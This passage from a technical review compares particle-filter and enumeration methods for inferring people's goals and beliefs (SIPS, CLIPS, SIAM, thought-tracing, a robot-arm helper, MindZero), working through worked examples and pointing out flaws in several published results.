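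Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran the filter with weaker proposals. With the crude proposal that picks any word-like tower, two particles score 0.115, well below enumeration's 0.153, and fifty score 0.160, slightly above it. Fifty particles with the best proposal score 0.176, so most of the filter's lead over enumeration comes from the proposal. The crude proposal scores only about 0.07 by itself, and planning raises that to 0.160 with fifty particles.

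A good proposal can have a lasting effect on the ranking in two ways. It almost never generates words that fit no tower in the scene, so these words drop out, whereas enumeration keeps giving each of them a little probability. If the filter leaves the choice of tower out of its weights, as the published description implies, it also favors words that extend the tower in progress. Either effect adds evidence from the towers' appearance to the planning model, so the final ranking can be more accurate than one based on appearance or planning alone. The published averages don't show how much each effect contributes.

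The exact posterior won't necessarily score highest on this measure. Suppose it correctly gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40%. Reporting those probabilities scores an average of 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, while putting all the probability on the first word scores 0.6. Systematically dropping the less likely words therefore raises the average score, though dropping words at random wouldn't. The posterior is also exact only under its model, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the scenes by hand instead of drawing them from that model.

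In most scenes, a person spelling a word builds part of it early, which suits a proposal that completes partial words. In the main results, two particles beat enumeration on the bottom-up friendly scenes (0.183 to 0.157) and the garden paths (0.139 to 0.109). They lost on the irrational alternatives (0.169 to 0.194) and the uncommon words (0.123 to 0.149). A collection with more uncommon words would have put enumeration ahead. With only 16 scenes, a lead of about 0.02 could easily depend on which scenes the researchers picked.

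Average probability also doesn't show how often the filter gives the true word zero probability. If resampling leaves the two particles with equal weights, as the usual methods do, the true word can only have a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. An average of 0.177 then means that the true word has probability 0 at least 65% of the time. A single such case makes the filter's log loss infinite, while enumeration never rules out a word that the blocks can spell.

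In *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan reports that open-ended SIPS takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action and matches the accuracy of exact inference over as many as 800 goals. Both claims fit the runtime table, but the 0.08 seconds is for a filter with two particles, and the accuracy is an average over many runs, while an assistant watching one person gets only one. The results in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* suggest using twenty particles in practice, which takes 0.44 seconds per action and keeps the spread across runs to 0.07.

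## Filters that enumerate goals or sum parts out exactly

When there are few possible goals, an observer can keep one hypothesis for each and never resample, so no goal is ever dropped. Several systems built on SIPS work this way, though some still call the hypotheses particles. These systems score each action with a Boltzmann policy and a deterministic planner, so extra copies of a hypothesis would add nothing.

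### One particle for every goal and belief

In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which players decide whether watching someone else is worth the time. The player has to reach a treasure chest on a 12-by-11 grid. Coloured barriers block some of the chests, and a player needs an amulet of the same colour to get past one. Several wizards share each colour, but only one of them has the amulet. Some other characters on the map know which wizard has it, but the player doesn't. The player loses 3 points for taking a step, 5 for approaching a wizard, and 1 for watching another character take a step.

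Watching helps only if the other character needs the amulet too, so the observer has to infer both a goal (which chest) and a belief (which wizard has the amulet). With three chests and four wizards there are 12 pairs, and the filter places one particle on each. After every action it multiplies each weight by

P(a | s, g, b) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Z

where Q is the cost of reaching chest g if wizard b has the amulet, and β is 0.5. If the planner uses the game's own costs, a step in the wrong direction adds 6 points to a trip, which makes it about 20 times less likely than a step in the right one. The filter then rescales the 12 weights. An expert's belief about the amulet is always correct, so inferring it also tells the player where to go.

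The model uses the posterior to decide whether the player should act now or keep watching. For each hypothesis, it simulates the character's next moves, counts the steps the player would have to watch, and adds the points the player would lose on the remaining trip. Suppose the player would lose 40 points by acting now. If the character needs the amulet, four more steps of watching will reveal the right wizard and leave a trip that loses 25 points, for a total of 29. If not, the player will watch six steps for nothing and lose 46 points in total. Watching is worthwhile if the probability that the character needs the amulet is above about 35%.

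Ying and colleagues tested the model in four experiments and analysed data from 298 people. They fixed its settings in advance instead of fitting them to the answers. Within each experiment, the model's number of watching steps correlated with the participants' at 0.90 to 0.95. Across all four, the concordance, a stricter measure that also penalises consistent over- or under-prediction, was 0.89. Three simpler models, which left out the inference, the cost comparison or both, reached at most 0.21.

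People still watched more than the model predicted. This is odd, because the printed formula for acting alone counts visits to every remaining wizard, although a real player would stop at the one with the amulet. The formula therefore undervalues acting, which should have led the model to watch too much.

The model infers goals without sampling, but when it decides whether to watch, it ignores any goal or belief with a probability below 0.1. It reads these probabilities from tables that Ying and colleagues computed beforehand, so the model can presumably consider an ignored goal again at the next step. Because of these tables, the study doesn't show how fast the filter would run online.

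### Adding rewards and costs

Sequential Inverse Agent Modeling (SIAM) enumerates more kinds of unknowns. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong, et al., 2025), a language model turns the description and pictures of a scene into a planning problem, and SIAM performs the inference. Each hypothesis combines a goal, a reward for each possible goal, a cost for each kind of action, and an initial belief about anything the agent can't see.

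SIAM sets each starting weight to the probability that an agent with those rewards and costs would choose that goal. Suppose an agent values a distant package at 10 and a nearby one at 8, and reaching them costs 6 and 2. The net values are 4 and 6, so under a Boltzmann choice the agent picks the nearby package with probability 0.88. If the agent heads for the distant package instead, that is evidence that it values that package even more highly.

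After each action, SIAM removes from the agent's belief the possibilities that the agent can now see are false. It computes the value of each available action in every state the agent considers possible, averages these values using the agent's probability for each state, and multiplies the weight by the resulting Boltzmann probability. The average is an approximation that treats all uncertainty as resolved after the next step, so it assigns no value to detours made only to gather information.

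Ying and colleagues compared the results with average human judgements. In a task about a student choosing a food truck, the correlations were 0.80 for the student's beliefs and 0.75 for desires. In a task about an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain, they were 0.87 for rewards and 0.75 for costs. In five versions of the gem maze, some with altered rules for keys, they ranged from 0.74 to 0.79, about the same as the agreement between two halves of the participants.

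They also let the language model answer the questions itself, using the same symbolic models but without SIAM. The correlations on the food-truck and astronaut tasks fell to between −0.08 and 0.20, which showed that the language model couldn't do the probabilistic reasoning even though it could set up the problem.

SIAM returns every hypothesis with its weight, without drawing or resampling any. The step before it still uses sampling, because the language model generates planning problems until one runs from start to finish. Ying and colleagues kept only one problem per scene. If that problem gets a rule of the maze wrong, SIAM computes exact weights for a maze with different rules from the one in the scene.

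### From four goals to 262,500 hypotheses

Beliefs are especially numerous because an agent can be unsure. In an earlier variant of SIPS, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, represented a belief by distributing k tokens over n possible states. With three tokens, an agent who is certain that a key is in box 1 has all three there, and an agent who thinks box 1 twice as likely as box 2 has two in one and one in the other. The number of possible beliefs is

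(n + k − 1)! / (k! × (n − 1)!)

They needed this detail to judge statements such as "the player thinks the key is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2", and they enumerated every combination of goal, belief and actual state.

Suppose a maze has four gems and a key hidden in one of five boxes. Distributing three tokens among the boxes gives 35 possible beliefs about where the key is. Suppose an observer using SIAM also allows three sets of action costs and five possible rewards for each gem, which gives 5⁴, or 625, sets of rewards.

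| Unknown | Possibilities | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 4 | 4 |
| Initial belief | 35 | 140 |
| Action costs | 3 | 420 |
| Rewards | 625 | 262,500 |

If a second key of another colour is in one of the other boxes, there are 20 possible arrangements of the keys, 1,540 beliefs and 11.55 million combinations.

In this example, the list of weights becomes unmanageable long before the planning does, because planning grows much more slowly. The best route to a gem depends on the gem, the action costs and where the keys are, but not on the rewards or the strength of the agent's beliefs. From any one position, the 262,500 hypotheses therefore share 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 routing problems, and the 11.55 million share 240. SIAM stores its search results for reuse.

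### Spoken instructions

Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Plan Search (CLIPS) is the 2024 system in which a robot helps a person reach a gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it four gems, four cost functions that reflect how much of the work the person would rather leave to the robot, and 33 values of β between 0.125 and 32, which makes 528 combinations.

For each gem and cost function, CLIPS plans for the person and the robot together, assuming the person expects the robot to do its part. It multiplies the weight by the probability of each action the person takes and, when the person speaks, by the probability of their words. To compute the probability of the words, it selects the steps of the joint plan that are worth mentioning, such as picking up a key, and lists the plausible commands that contain up to three of them. A language model then gives the probability of the person's words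 under each command.

Suppose the person says, "Can you pass me the red key?" The plan for the red gem yields four equally likely commands. The sentence has probability 0.01 under the command that asks for the red key and 0.0001 under each of the other three, so its average probability is about 0.0026. For a gem whose plan involves no red key, the sentence has probability 0.0001 under every command. Hearing it therefore multiplies the odds of the red gem over the other gem by about 26.

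CLIPS leaves the robot's own actions out of the update. Otherwise, a robot that had not yet moved would treat its inaction as evidence that the person's plan needed no help.

In 30 maze problems, CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from words alone, 0.31 from actions alone and 0.67 for human raters. In 25 problems in a simulated household, with 6 to 12 possible goals, the averages were 0.63 for CLIPS, 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone. The robot also helped better when it used both words and actions. In the maze, plans based on actions alone took 1.68 times as long as those based on both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed these problems to test ambiguous instructions, and in some of them the person spoke before acting at all. The low scores for actions alone are therefore little evidence of how well a filter does with a longer stretch of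 behaviour.

Zhi-Xuan's thesis describes CLIPS as SIPS integrated with language models. In the CLIPS experiments, however, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues enumerated the goals and commands rather than sampling them, to avoid random error. They warn that enumeration fails when there are too many goals, plans and commands.

The 33 values of β add very little computation, because β affects only how reliably the person follows the plan. CLIPS plans for the 16 combinations of gem and cost function and sums over β within each. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4, and the person takes the better of two actions whose costs differ by 1. The action has probability 0.62 if β is 0.5 and 0.98 if β is 4, so its likelihood is the average, 0.80. The probability that β is 4 then rises from 0.50 to 0.61.

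### Sampling some variables and computing the rest

Summing out a variable in this way is called Rao-Blackwellization, and it is most useful when the filter has to sample something else. The general method for particle filters dates from around 2000. Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues (2013), in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, divide the hidden variables into two groups, r and x, such that x is easy to work out once r is known. Each particle holds a sampled history of r and an exact probability distribution over x. If the filter extends r by drawing from the model, it multiplies the weight by

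P(new observation | earlier observations, r)

which already averages over every possible x.

For example, suppose a person is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful person would take the observed step with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.3, so the true likelihood is 0.6. A filter that samples the person's character for each of ten particles and averages the results is typically off by about 0.1. Summing over the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives exactly 0.6.

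Doucet and colleagues proved that, with the same number of particles, summing out x exactly never increases the variance of the weights or of the two sums whose ratio gives the filter's estimate. The random error comes partly from drawing r and partly from drawing x for each r, and the exact calculation removes only the second part. The proof covers basic importance sampling without resampling. It doesn't guarantee a better estimate in the same amount of time, since each particle usually takes longer to process. The exact calculation is worth the extra time when x would vary a lot from draw to draw.

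One example is a robot that maps a grid of black and white squares with unreliable wheels and an unreliable sensor. A 10-by-10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible colourings. Once the filter has sampled a path for the robot, it can infer the colour of each square separately, so it sampled only the path. It gave good results with 100 particles.

Researchers in plan recognition adopted the method early. Bui, Venkatesh and West (2011), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, studied people whose plans have several levels, such as leaving a building, reaching a particular corridor on the way, and taking the next step. Ten options at each of five levels could produce 100,000 combinations to track. Bui and colleagues showed that the calculation is compact if the observer knows the sequence of states and when each subplan starts and ends. Their filter samples this information and computes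 the rest exactly, so the number of variables it samples doesn't grow with the number of levels. They used it to recognise people's behaviour in surveillance video.

Liao, Fox and Kautz applied Rao-Blackwellized filters to GPS data in *Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines* (2004) to infer a traveller's destination and means of transport. *Modeling Transportation Routines using Hybrid Dynamic Mixed Networks* (2012) extended the method to models with strict constraints. It takes the constraints into account in the proposal, because a filter that ignores them when sampling may have to reject many of its particles.

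### The destination of a moving agent

The filter by Wang and colleagues samples an agent's destination, the radius of its target area and its arrival time, and computes its current position exactly. They assume that the agent heads straight for its destination and slows down as it approaches:

velocity = −λ × (position − destination) + disturbance

The rate λ is the larger of 2d/r and ln(2R/r)/t, where d is the largest possible disturbance, r is the target's radius, R is the radius of the whole area and t is the arrival time. This rate guarantees that the agent is inside the target by time t. Wang and colleagues then replace the bounded disturbance with Gaussian noise, which lets them use a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking linear motion with Gaussian errors.

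Suppose an agent moving in one dimension was at 0 a second ago and λ is 0.2. A particle with destination 10 predicts that the agent is now at 2, and a particle with destination −10 predicts −2. The observer measures 1. If the predictions and the measurement are equally uncertain, the Kalman step moves each estimate halfway towards the measurement, to 1.5 and −0.5.

The exact method scores each particle by its prediction before this correction. If each variance is 1, the first destination becomes 7.4 times as probable relative to the second. Wang and colleagues' printed formula scores the corrected positions instead, which gives a factor of only 2.7. It uses the measurement twice, to correct each estimate and then to score it, so a wrong destination scores higher than it should. Their formula for the uncertainty of the prediction also doesn't match the motion model. With λ at 0.2 and steps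 of a tenth of a second, the model keeps 96% of the previous variance, but the printed formula keeps 4%. The program may differ from the paper on both points.

Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulations with 1,200 particles. By their criterion, the filter identified the agent's intention after 3.3 seconds on average. Their better estimator had average final errors of 0.23 metres for the destination, 0.26 metres for the radius and 0.73 seconds for the arrival time. The agents moved exactly as the filter assumed, apart from noise. The paper doesn't compare the filter with an ordinary particle filter, so the results don't show how much Rao-Blackwellization helped.

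The last two errors are surprisingly small. Radius and arrival time affect the predicted motion only through λ, so no observation can distinguish two hypotheses that share a destination and a value of λ. For example, every arrival time of 20 seconds or more gives the same λ when the disturbance limit is 0.2, as in the tests, the radius is 2 and the area has a radius of 50. The accuracy may depend a lot on the ranges of radii and times that the filter considered, which the paper doesn't state.

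This filter handles the agent's position exactly, though the observer can almost see the position anyway. It samples the destination, so the right one can still disappear from the samples.

### When to enumerate

An observer should enumerate the goals when it can score all of them before the agent's next action. Sampling would then save time the observer doesn't need and would introduce random error and a risk of extinction.

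The number of separate planning problems is usually the first thing to check, and it can be much smaller than the number of hypotheses. If each problem takes 10 milliseconds and the agent acts once a second, the observer can solve about 100 between actions. CLIPS's 528 combinations would fit easily because they need only 16 plans, but the 807 words in the largest block-stacking problem would not, because each word needs its own plan. When the goals fit but some other unknown has too many values, the observer can enumerate the goals and sample only that unknown.

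That other unknown is often the hidden plan, because a particle in the original SIPS can hold only one of the many partial plans a person might be following. On the open floor described earlier, a random two-step plan matches the person's first two steps only 20% or 30% of the time. With one particle per gem, the right gem's particle would therefore usually be in the wrong place at least once, and its weight would fall by a factor of about 9 million. The right gem would still be on the list, but its probability would be close to zero.

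If each sampled plan has a 20% chance of matching, the observer needs 14 plans per gem for a 95% chance that at least one matches. Each gem's likelihood is then an average over sampled plans, so it has sampling error. If the filter resamples, it must do so separately within each gem to keep every gem in the set.

CLIPS, SIAM and the 2026 model avoid this by treating mistakes as slips in single actions, so they have no random plans to sample. To allow for people who plan badly, a filter could also enumerate a few search budgets, as CLIPS does with values of β. But each budget would need its own searches, and the choice between equally good routes would still be random.

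## Language models that propose or score the hypotheses

In the word game, an n-gram model proposes the goals, and its probabilities can in principle be used to correct the weights. Nobody has a similar table of what people might want in a kitchen or believe in a story. A large language model can propose goals and beliefs in plain words and score how well each one explains an action. CLIPS used one to score what a person said, and later systems also use one to generate the hypotheses.

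### Four guesses about a character's thoughts

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, introduced thought-tracing, which follows one character through a written story. It holds four hypotheses about what the character is thinking, each a short text such as "David thinks the object may be in the stove." The algorithm works as follows:

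1. It splits the story into the character's actions and descriptions of the situation. The language model then infers what the character perceived at each point.
2. The model writes four hypotheses for the first step, each with a weight of 1/4.
3. At every later step, the model rewrites each hypothesis in light of the story so far, including the character's latest action.
4. If the character has acted, the model rates how likely that action was under each hypothesis. It chooses from six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program turns the ratings into numbers and rescales them to add up to one.
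5. If the effective sample size is below 2, the program resamples.
6. If the hypotheses are too similar in wording, the model paraphrases them.

The model then summarises the hypotheses for each step, taking their weights into account, and the program inserts the summaries into the story. A language model answers questions about the annotated story.

Suppose "very likely" counts as 0.9 and "very unlikely" as 0.05. If one hypothesis gets the top rating and the other three get the bottom one, the effective sample size is 1.35 and the program resamples. If two get the top rating and two get the bottom one, the effective sample size is 2.2 and the program keeps all four.

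The model always picks the most probable next word, so two identical hypotheses would normally develop identically, and paraphrasing is a way to separate them. But the program measures similarity by wording, not meaning. It divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and the threshold is 0.25. "Anna thinks the key is in the box" and "Anna thinks the key is in the drawer" share six of eight distinct words and score 0.75, so the program would ask for a paraphrase even though the hypotheses already disagree on the point that matters, which is where Anna thinks the key is.

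### Better on beliefs, worse on goals

Kim and colleagues tested thought-tracing on four sets of questions. ParaphrasedToMi has 600 questions about characters who may hold false beliefs. BigToM has the 249 questions that remained after 510 people checked the answers. FANToM has 64 conversations that people join and leave, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. MMToM-QA has 200 questions about what a person searching an apartment believes and wants.

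The table gives the percentage scores for GPT-4o. "Chain of thought" means asking the model to reason in writing before it answers.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | Chain of thought | Thought-tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaphrasedToMi | 59.5 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| BigToM | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| FANToM | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| MMToM-QA | 56.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |

One of the MMToM-QA scores for GPT-4o with chain of thought looks wrong. The model scored 82.3 on belief questions and 56.1 on goal questions, which would average about 69, not 56. If the separate scores are right, thought-tracing gave no improvement over chain of thought on this benchmark.

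In Kim and colleagues' results, thought-tracing lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMToM-QA from 47 to 44, although they write that it improved every model on every benchmark.

The goal questions are the most relevant here, and thought-tracing made all four models worse at them. GPT-4o fell from 39.8 to 37.8, Llama from 42.9 to 27.6, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 28.6 to 21.4 and Qwen 2.5 72B from 32.7 to 29.6. Each question has two answers, so random guessing would score 50. Adding chain of thought raised the scores to between 35.7 and 46.9, still below chance.

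Scores this far below chance suggest a consistent mistake, and Kim and colleagues found one in the errors. If a character kept coming across an object without picking it up, the models often guessed that the character wanted it. Inverse planning gives the opposite answer, since someone who wanted the object would have taken it and stopped searching. The filter can't correct this by reweighting, because the same language model proposes the wrong goal and scores how well it explains the actions.

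Weighting the hypotheses contributed little. When Kim and colleagues gave all hypotheses equal weight throughout, GPT-4o's score fell by 4.2 points on ParaphrasedToMi and 4.0 on MMToM-QA, and didn't change on FANToM. When they left out the step that infers what the character perceived, the score fell by 16.2, 7.0 and 17.0 points on the same three benchmarks, respectively. Most of the gain on false beliefs therefore seems to come from tracking who saw what, which doesn't require a particle filter.

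### From rejected plans to a joystick

Thought-tracing starts from a finished story, whereas *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), an early household helper in simulated apartments, infers a person's goal online. The goal is one of 661 household tasks, such as putting three forks and four plates in the dishwasher. A neural network proposes 20 goals based on how the apartment has changed since the start. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps.

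NOPA deletes a particle if the person does something that appears nowhere in its predicted plan, rather than giving particles graded weights. When none are left, or after 15 steps, it draws 20 new ones. The helper looks for subgoals that many of the surviving particles share. If most of their goals require plates but differ on which table to use, it can hand the plates to the person.

The network learned its proposals from 6,000 simulated episodes of the same five types of task. A general language model doesn't need this training. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one in a system for a real robot arm in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*. A person steers the arm with a joystick to do things like open an oven or clean a plate. The system guesses the goal and adds some movement of its own.

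A camera program turns the scene into a written description, and the language model proposes goals that each pair an action with an object, such as Open(Oven). The language model also wrote the robot's skills, which are short programs that give the direction the arm should move next for a particular goal. If the robot has no skill for a goal, it assumes a straight line to the object.

### When to stop asking for goals

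The number of particles depends on how varied the language model's proposals are. The system requests many proposals at once and goes through them one at a time, putting those that mean the same thing into one group. After each proposal, it estimates the coverage, which is the probability that another proposal would fall into an existing group:

coverage = 1 − (groups with only one proposal) / (proposals so far)

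This is the Good-Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find. The system stops when coverage reaches 0.95.

Suppose the first of 20 proposals is to push the microwave and nothing like it comes up again. The other 19 are to open the oven (10 times), pick up the sponge (6) and pour coffee (3). Only one group has a single member, so the coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 and the system stops generating proposals. It drops the microwave goal and gives the other three starting weights of 10/19, 6/19 and 3/19, or 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. If two goals had each come up only once, the coverage would have been 0.90 and the system would have continued.

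Before the twentieth proposal, the rule can be met only if every group has at least two members. For example, if the first two proposals are the same, the estimated coverage is 1 and the system stops with one goal. Requiring a minimum number of proposals would prevent this, but Fu and colleagues don't mention one.

The estimate also measures only how well the system has sampled the language model. If the model never proposes the person's goal, coverage can be 1 even though that goal is missing, as "chump" was in the word game.

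### How the joystick changes the weights

At each update, the system compares the person's joystick movement, averaged over a second, with the direction that each goal's skill suggests. The likelihood is

P(movement | goal) ∝ exp(β × (similarity + 1))

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

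Suppose the person moves straight towards the sponge, at right angles to the directions for the oven and the coffee, and β is 1. Each update multiplies the sponge's odds relative to the other goals by 2.7. The sponge's weight rises from 0.32 to 0.56, then to 0.77 and 0.90. Once a goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot begins to help, but its action makes up only a tenth of the blended movement. The person can easily override it, and always controls the gripper.

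The system caps each weight at 0.95. Without this cap, 20 updates in favour of the sponge would make it about 290 million times as likely as the oven. If the person then turned towards the oven, the oven would need another 20 updates to catch up. With the cap, it needs four, assuming the other goals share the remaining 5% in their old proportions. Bayes' rule for a fixed goal doesn't allow such a cap. The cap has much the same effect as assuming a small chance that the person changes goals at any moment, which is realistic for someone making a snack.

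Rescaled weights can't show that every goal on the list is wrong, so the system has a separate check. If the person's movement is more than 90 degrees away from the suggested direction for every goal, the system selects none of them and returns full control to the person. The original SIPS has no such check.

However, the check is easy to pass. If two goals call for exactly opposite movements, any movement is within 90 degrees of at least one of them, so a person reaching for something that isn't on the list would always pass.

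### A list that changes with the task

Fu and colleagues let the goal change along the way, instead of fixing it for each particle as SIPS does. While the joystick updates are running, the language model periodically receives a new description of the scene and the goals that the person has completed or the system has rejected. It then proposes a new list of goals. After the oven opens, for example, the list might include putting food in it. If the person's movements didn't fit any of the old goals, the model can also take that into account.

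As they describe it, the goals in each new list get starting weights based on how often the language model proposed them. If a new list arrived when someone was already halfway to the sponge, the sponge would lose the weight it had gained from the joystick input. This reset would be reasonable if the person had just changed goals, but its timing depends on when the language model returns an answer.

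### Twelve people and a robot arm

Fu and colleagues asked 12 people to carry out tabletop tasks with their system and three alternatives: teleoperation without assistance, SAPS, and CASPER. SAPS combines joystick input with the output of a pretrained network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Participants using it stated their goal aloud. CASPER uses a vision-language model to infer the goal, then performs the whole task itself.

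The new system succeeded more often than SAPS and CASPER, and took less time, on tasks where SAPS had extra training and both CASPER and the new system had suitable skills. Success meant finishing within 90 seconds. CASPER lost time because it often guessed the wrong task and the person had to override it.

The third scene had tasks that the systems had not been prepared for. SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time. The new system had no skills for these tasks at first, so the person had to do everything. It then wrote skills from those demonstrations and succeeded every time by the third attempt. Participants repeated this scene only with the new system, so part of the improvement could come from their practice.

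The new system had success rates and completion times similar to plain teleoperation's, but people spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it to the alternatives, and the other chose plain teleoperation.

The study doesn't isolate the filter's contribution. CASPER used the same language model and starting skills as the new system, but it inferred goals differently and took a different amount of control. Testing the new system with a fixed list of goals would have shown how much the changing list helped. Printed markers on the objects let the camera identify them reliably, which made it easier to propose sensible goals.

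### Where they depart from sequential Monte Carlo

*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a proper particle filter that generates text with a language model and corrects the particle weights for the proposal at every word. Neither of the two systems discussed here meets all the requirements of such a filter.

| Requirement | Thought-tracing | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old weight and multiply it | No, each weight depends only on the latest action | Yes, until a new list arrives |
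| Correct for the proposal | No | Partly, if the model's proposals represent the prior |
| Score new hypotheses on past actions | No, but the model reads the past actions when it writes them | No, but the model sees completed and rejected goals |
| Use a calibrated likelihood | Untested six-point scale | Valid formula with an untested β |
| Resample in proportion to weight | Yes | No resampling |
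| Preserve the posterior when adding variety | No, it paraphrases without an acceptance test | No, it replaces the list |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't compute full importance weights, because most companies' interfaces don't provide the probabilities needed. This matters because the language model's input already includes the character's latest action when it generates the new hypothesis. Suppose a character is equally likely to think that a key is in box 1 or box 2, then walks to box 1. The walk has probability 0.8 under the first belief and 0.2 under the second, so the correct posterior for box 1 is 0.8. A good proposal that takes the walk into account will suggest box 1 with probability 0.8, so the correct weights are equal. Thought-tracing would instead weight the two hypotheses by 0.8 and 0.2, which counts the walk twice and raises the probability of box 1 to about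 94%.

Thought-tracing also discards evidence from earlier actions. If one hypothesis gave the previous action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, and both give the latest action 0.5, the first should be nine times as probable, but Thought-tracing gives them equal weights. Equal weights would be correct if the program had resampled after the previous action, which it often doesn't do. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the model can take earlier actions into account when it rewrites a hypothesis.

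The robot arm's starting weights are easier to justify. If the language model proposes goals about as often as people have them, its proposals are draws from the prior, and the number of times each goal comes up is the right starting weight. Removing goals that came up only once departs slightly from this rule by giving them a probability of zero. A mismatch between the language model's proposals and what people want in a particular kitchen would be a larger problem, and Fu and colleagues didn't test for that separately.

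Calibration is the hardest requirement to check. The formula for joystick movements is a valid probability distribution over directions, and its normalising constant is the same for every goal, but the right value of β depends on how accurately people steer. In thought-tracing, the language model supplies the ratings. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank expressions such as "unlikely" in roughly the same order as people do but attach inflated probabilities to them. Thought-tracing's rating options include percentages, which may help. Kim and colleagues chose the scale because it gave better and more stable results than the model's own word probabilities, not because it was calibrated.

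*AutoToM* (2025) describes a method that follows Bayes' rule more closely. The language model proposes a few values for each unknown, such as a goal or belief, and estimates the conditional probabilities that link them. The method then combines these estimates in an explicit calculation. According to the paper, the estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. This is common for a household helper, which may have to decide whether someone wants two plates or three.

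### How much exactness a helper needs

A helper may not need the exact posterior. NOPA either keeps or deletes each particle, yet in simulated tests it sped up the tasks more than any alternative that wasn't given the goal. In an experiment with 10 people, it performed about as well with human partners as with simulated ones. NOPA can help without an exact posterior because different goals often call for the same help. For the robot arm, it is enough to determine whether one goal is much more likely than the others, and a wrong guess does little harm when the robot provides a tenth of the movement.

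Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, found that approximate weights can be very useful. Their particles are plain-language rules that explain a set of labelled examples. Zhang et al. can't compute how likely the language model was to write a given rule, so their acceptance test compares only how well the old and new rules fit the data. The test therefore no longer guarantees the right posterior. In one task, the hidden rule was that a number is labelled 1 when the sum of its digits is even. Accepting every proposed revision without the test lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. A weighted set of rules was right every time, while an unweighted vote among five independent runs averaged 67% accuracy.

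The program can check the predictions of those rules against known labels, which it can't do for guesses about people's goals. When the language model itself supplies the likelihood, as in thought-tracing, its guesses have no independent check, and the models' mistake about unwanted objects went uncorrected.

Errors in the weights also matter more when a helper acts only once a goal's probability reaches a threshold. Suppose two goals are equally likely before an action, and the correct posterior after it is 0.75 and 0.25. Counting the action twice gives 0.90 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.8, the helper would act on the double-counted posterior but not on the correct one. It would then be wrong a quarter of the time, rather than the tenth of the time implied by the double-counted posterior.

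### Training a model to give the probabilities

A language model could also update the probabilities of the hypotheses. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on invented proteins, giving them a prior and rules for how each experiment produces its results. Models generally violated the theorem when they answered without reasoning, but modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly. With access to code, they could closely approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. These tests supply the prior and likelihood, but an observer of people has to work out how someone with a given goal would behave.

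Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small models to output a list of hypotheses and their probabilities directly. Nobody tells the model the true goals during training. It receives a reward for each list:

R = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here mᵢ is a hypothesis about the person's goal or belief, and qᵢ is the probability the model assigns to it. A planner or another language model estimates the likelihood of the actions. The prior is either uniform or comes from a language model that evaluates whether a goal makes sense. The last term rewards the model for spreading probability across the hypotheses.

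For a fixed list of distinct hypotheses, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior times the likelihood is 0.3 for one hypothesis and 0.1 for another. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 give a reward of −0.92, compared with −1.06 for an even split and −1.20 for certainty about the first. MindZero therefore still relies on inverse planning, but does the computationally intensive part during training.

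The printed formula can reward duplicate hypotheses. If the model lists the first hypothesis twice and gives each copy a probability of 0.5, the reward rises to −0.51, although the list now contains only one distinct hypothesis. The program would have to merge or forbid duplicates to prevent this, and the paper doesn't specify whether it does.

Zhang and colleagues compared MindZero with thought-tracing and AutoToM on all 600 MMToM-QA questions. The table shows the percentage each method answered correctly.

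| Language model | Alone | Thought-tracing | AutoToM | MindZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.8 | 43.5 | 51.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3 | 44.3 | 54.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 76.5 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2 | 72.3 | 80.2 | not tested |

With Llama-3.2-3B, thought-tracing needed about 53 times as much computation as MindZero. MindZero had the advantage of being trained on episodes from the same benchmark, with the answers narrowed to two options as in the test. The other methods had no special training, but AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash still scored highest.

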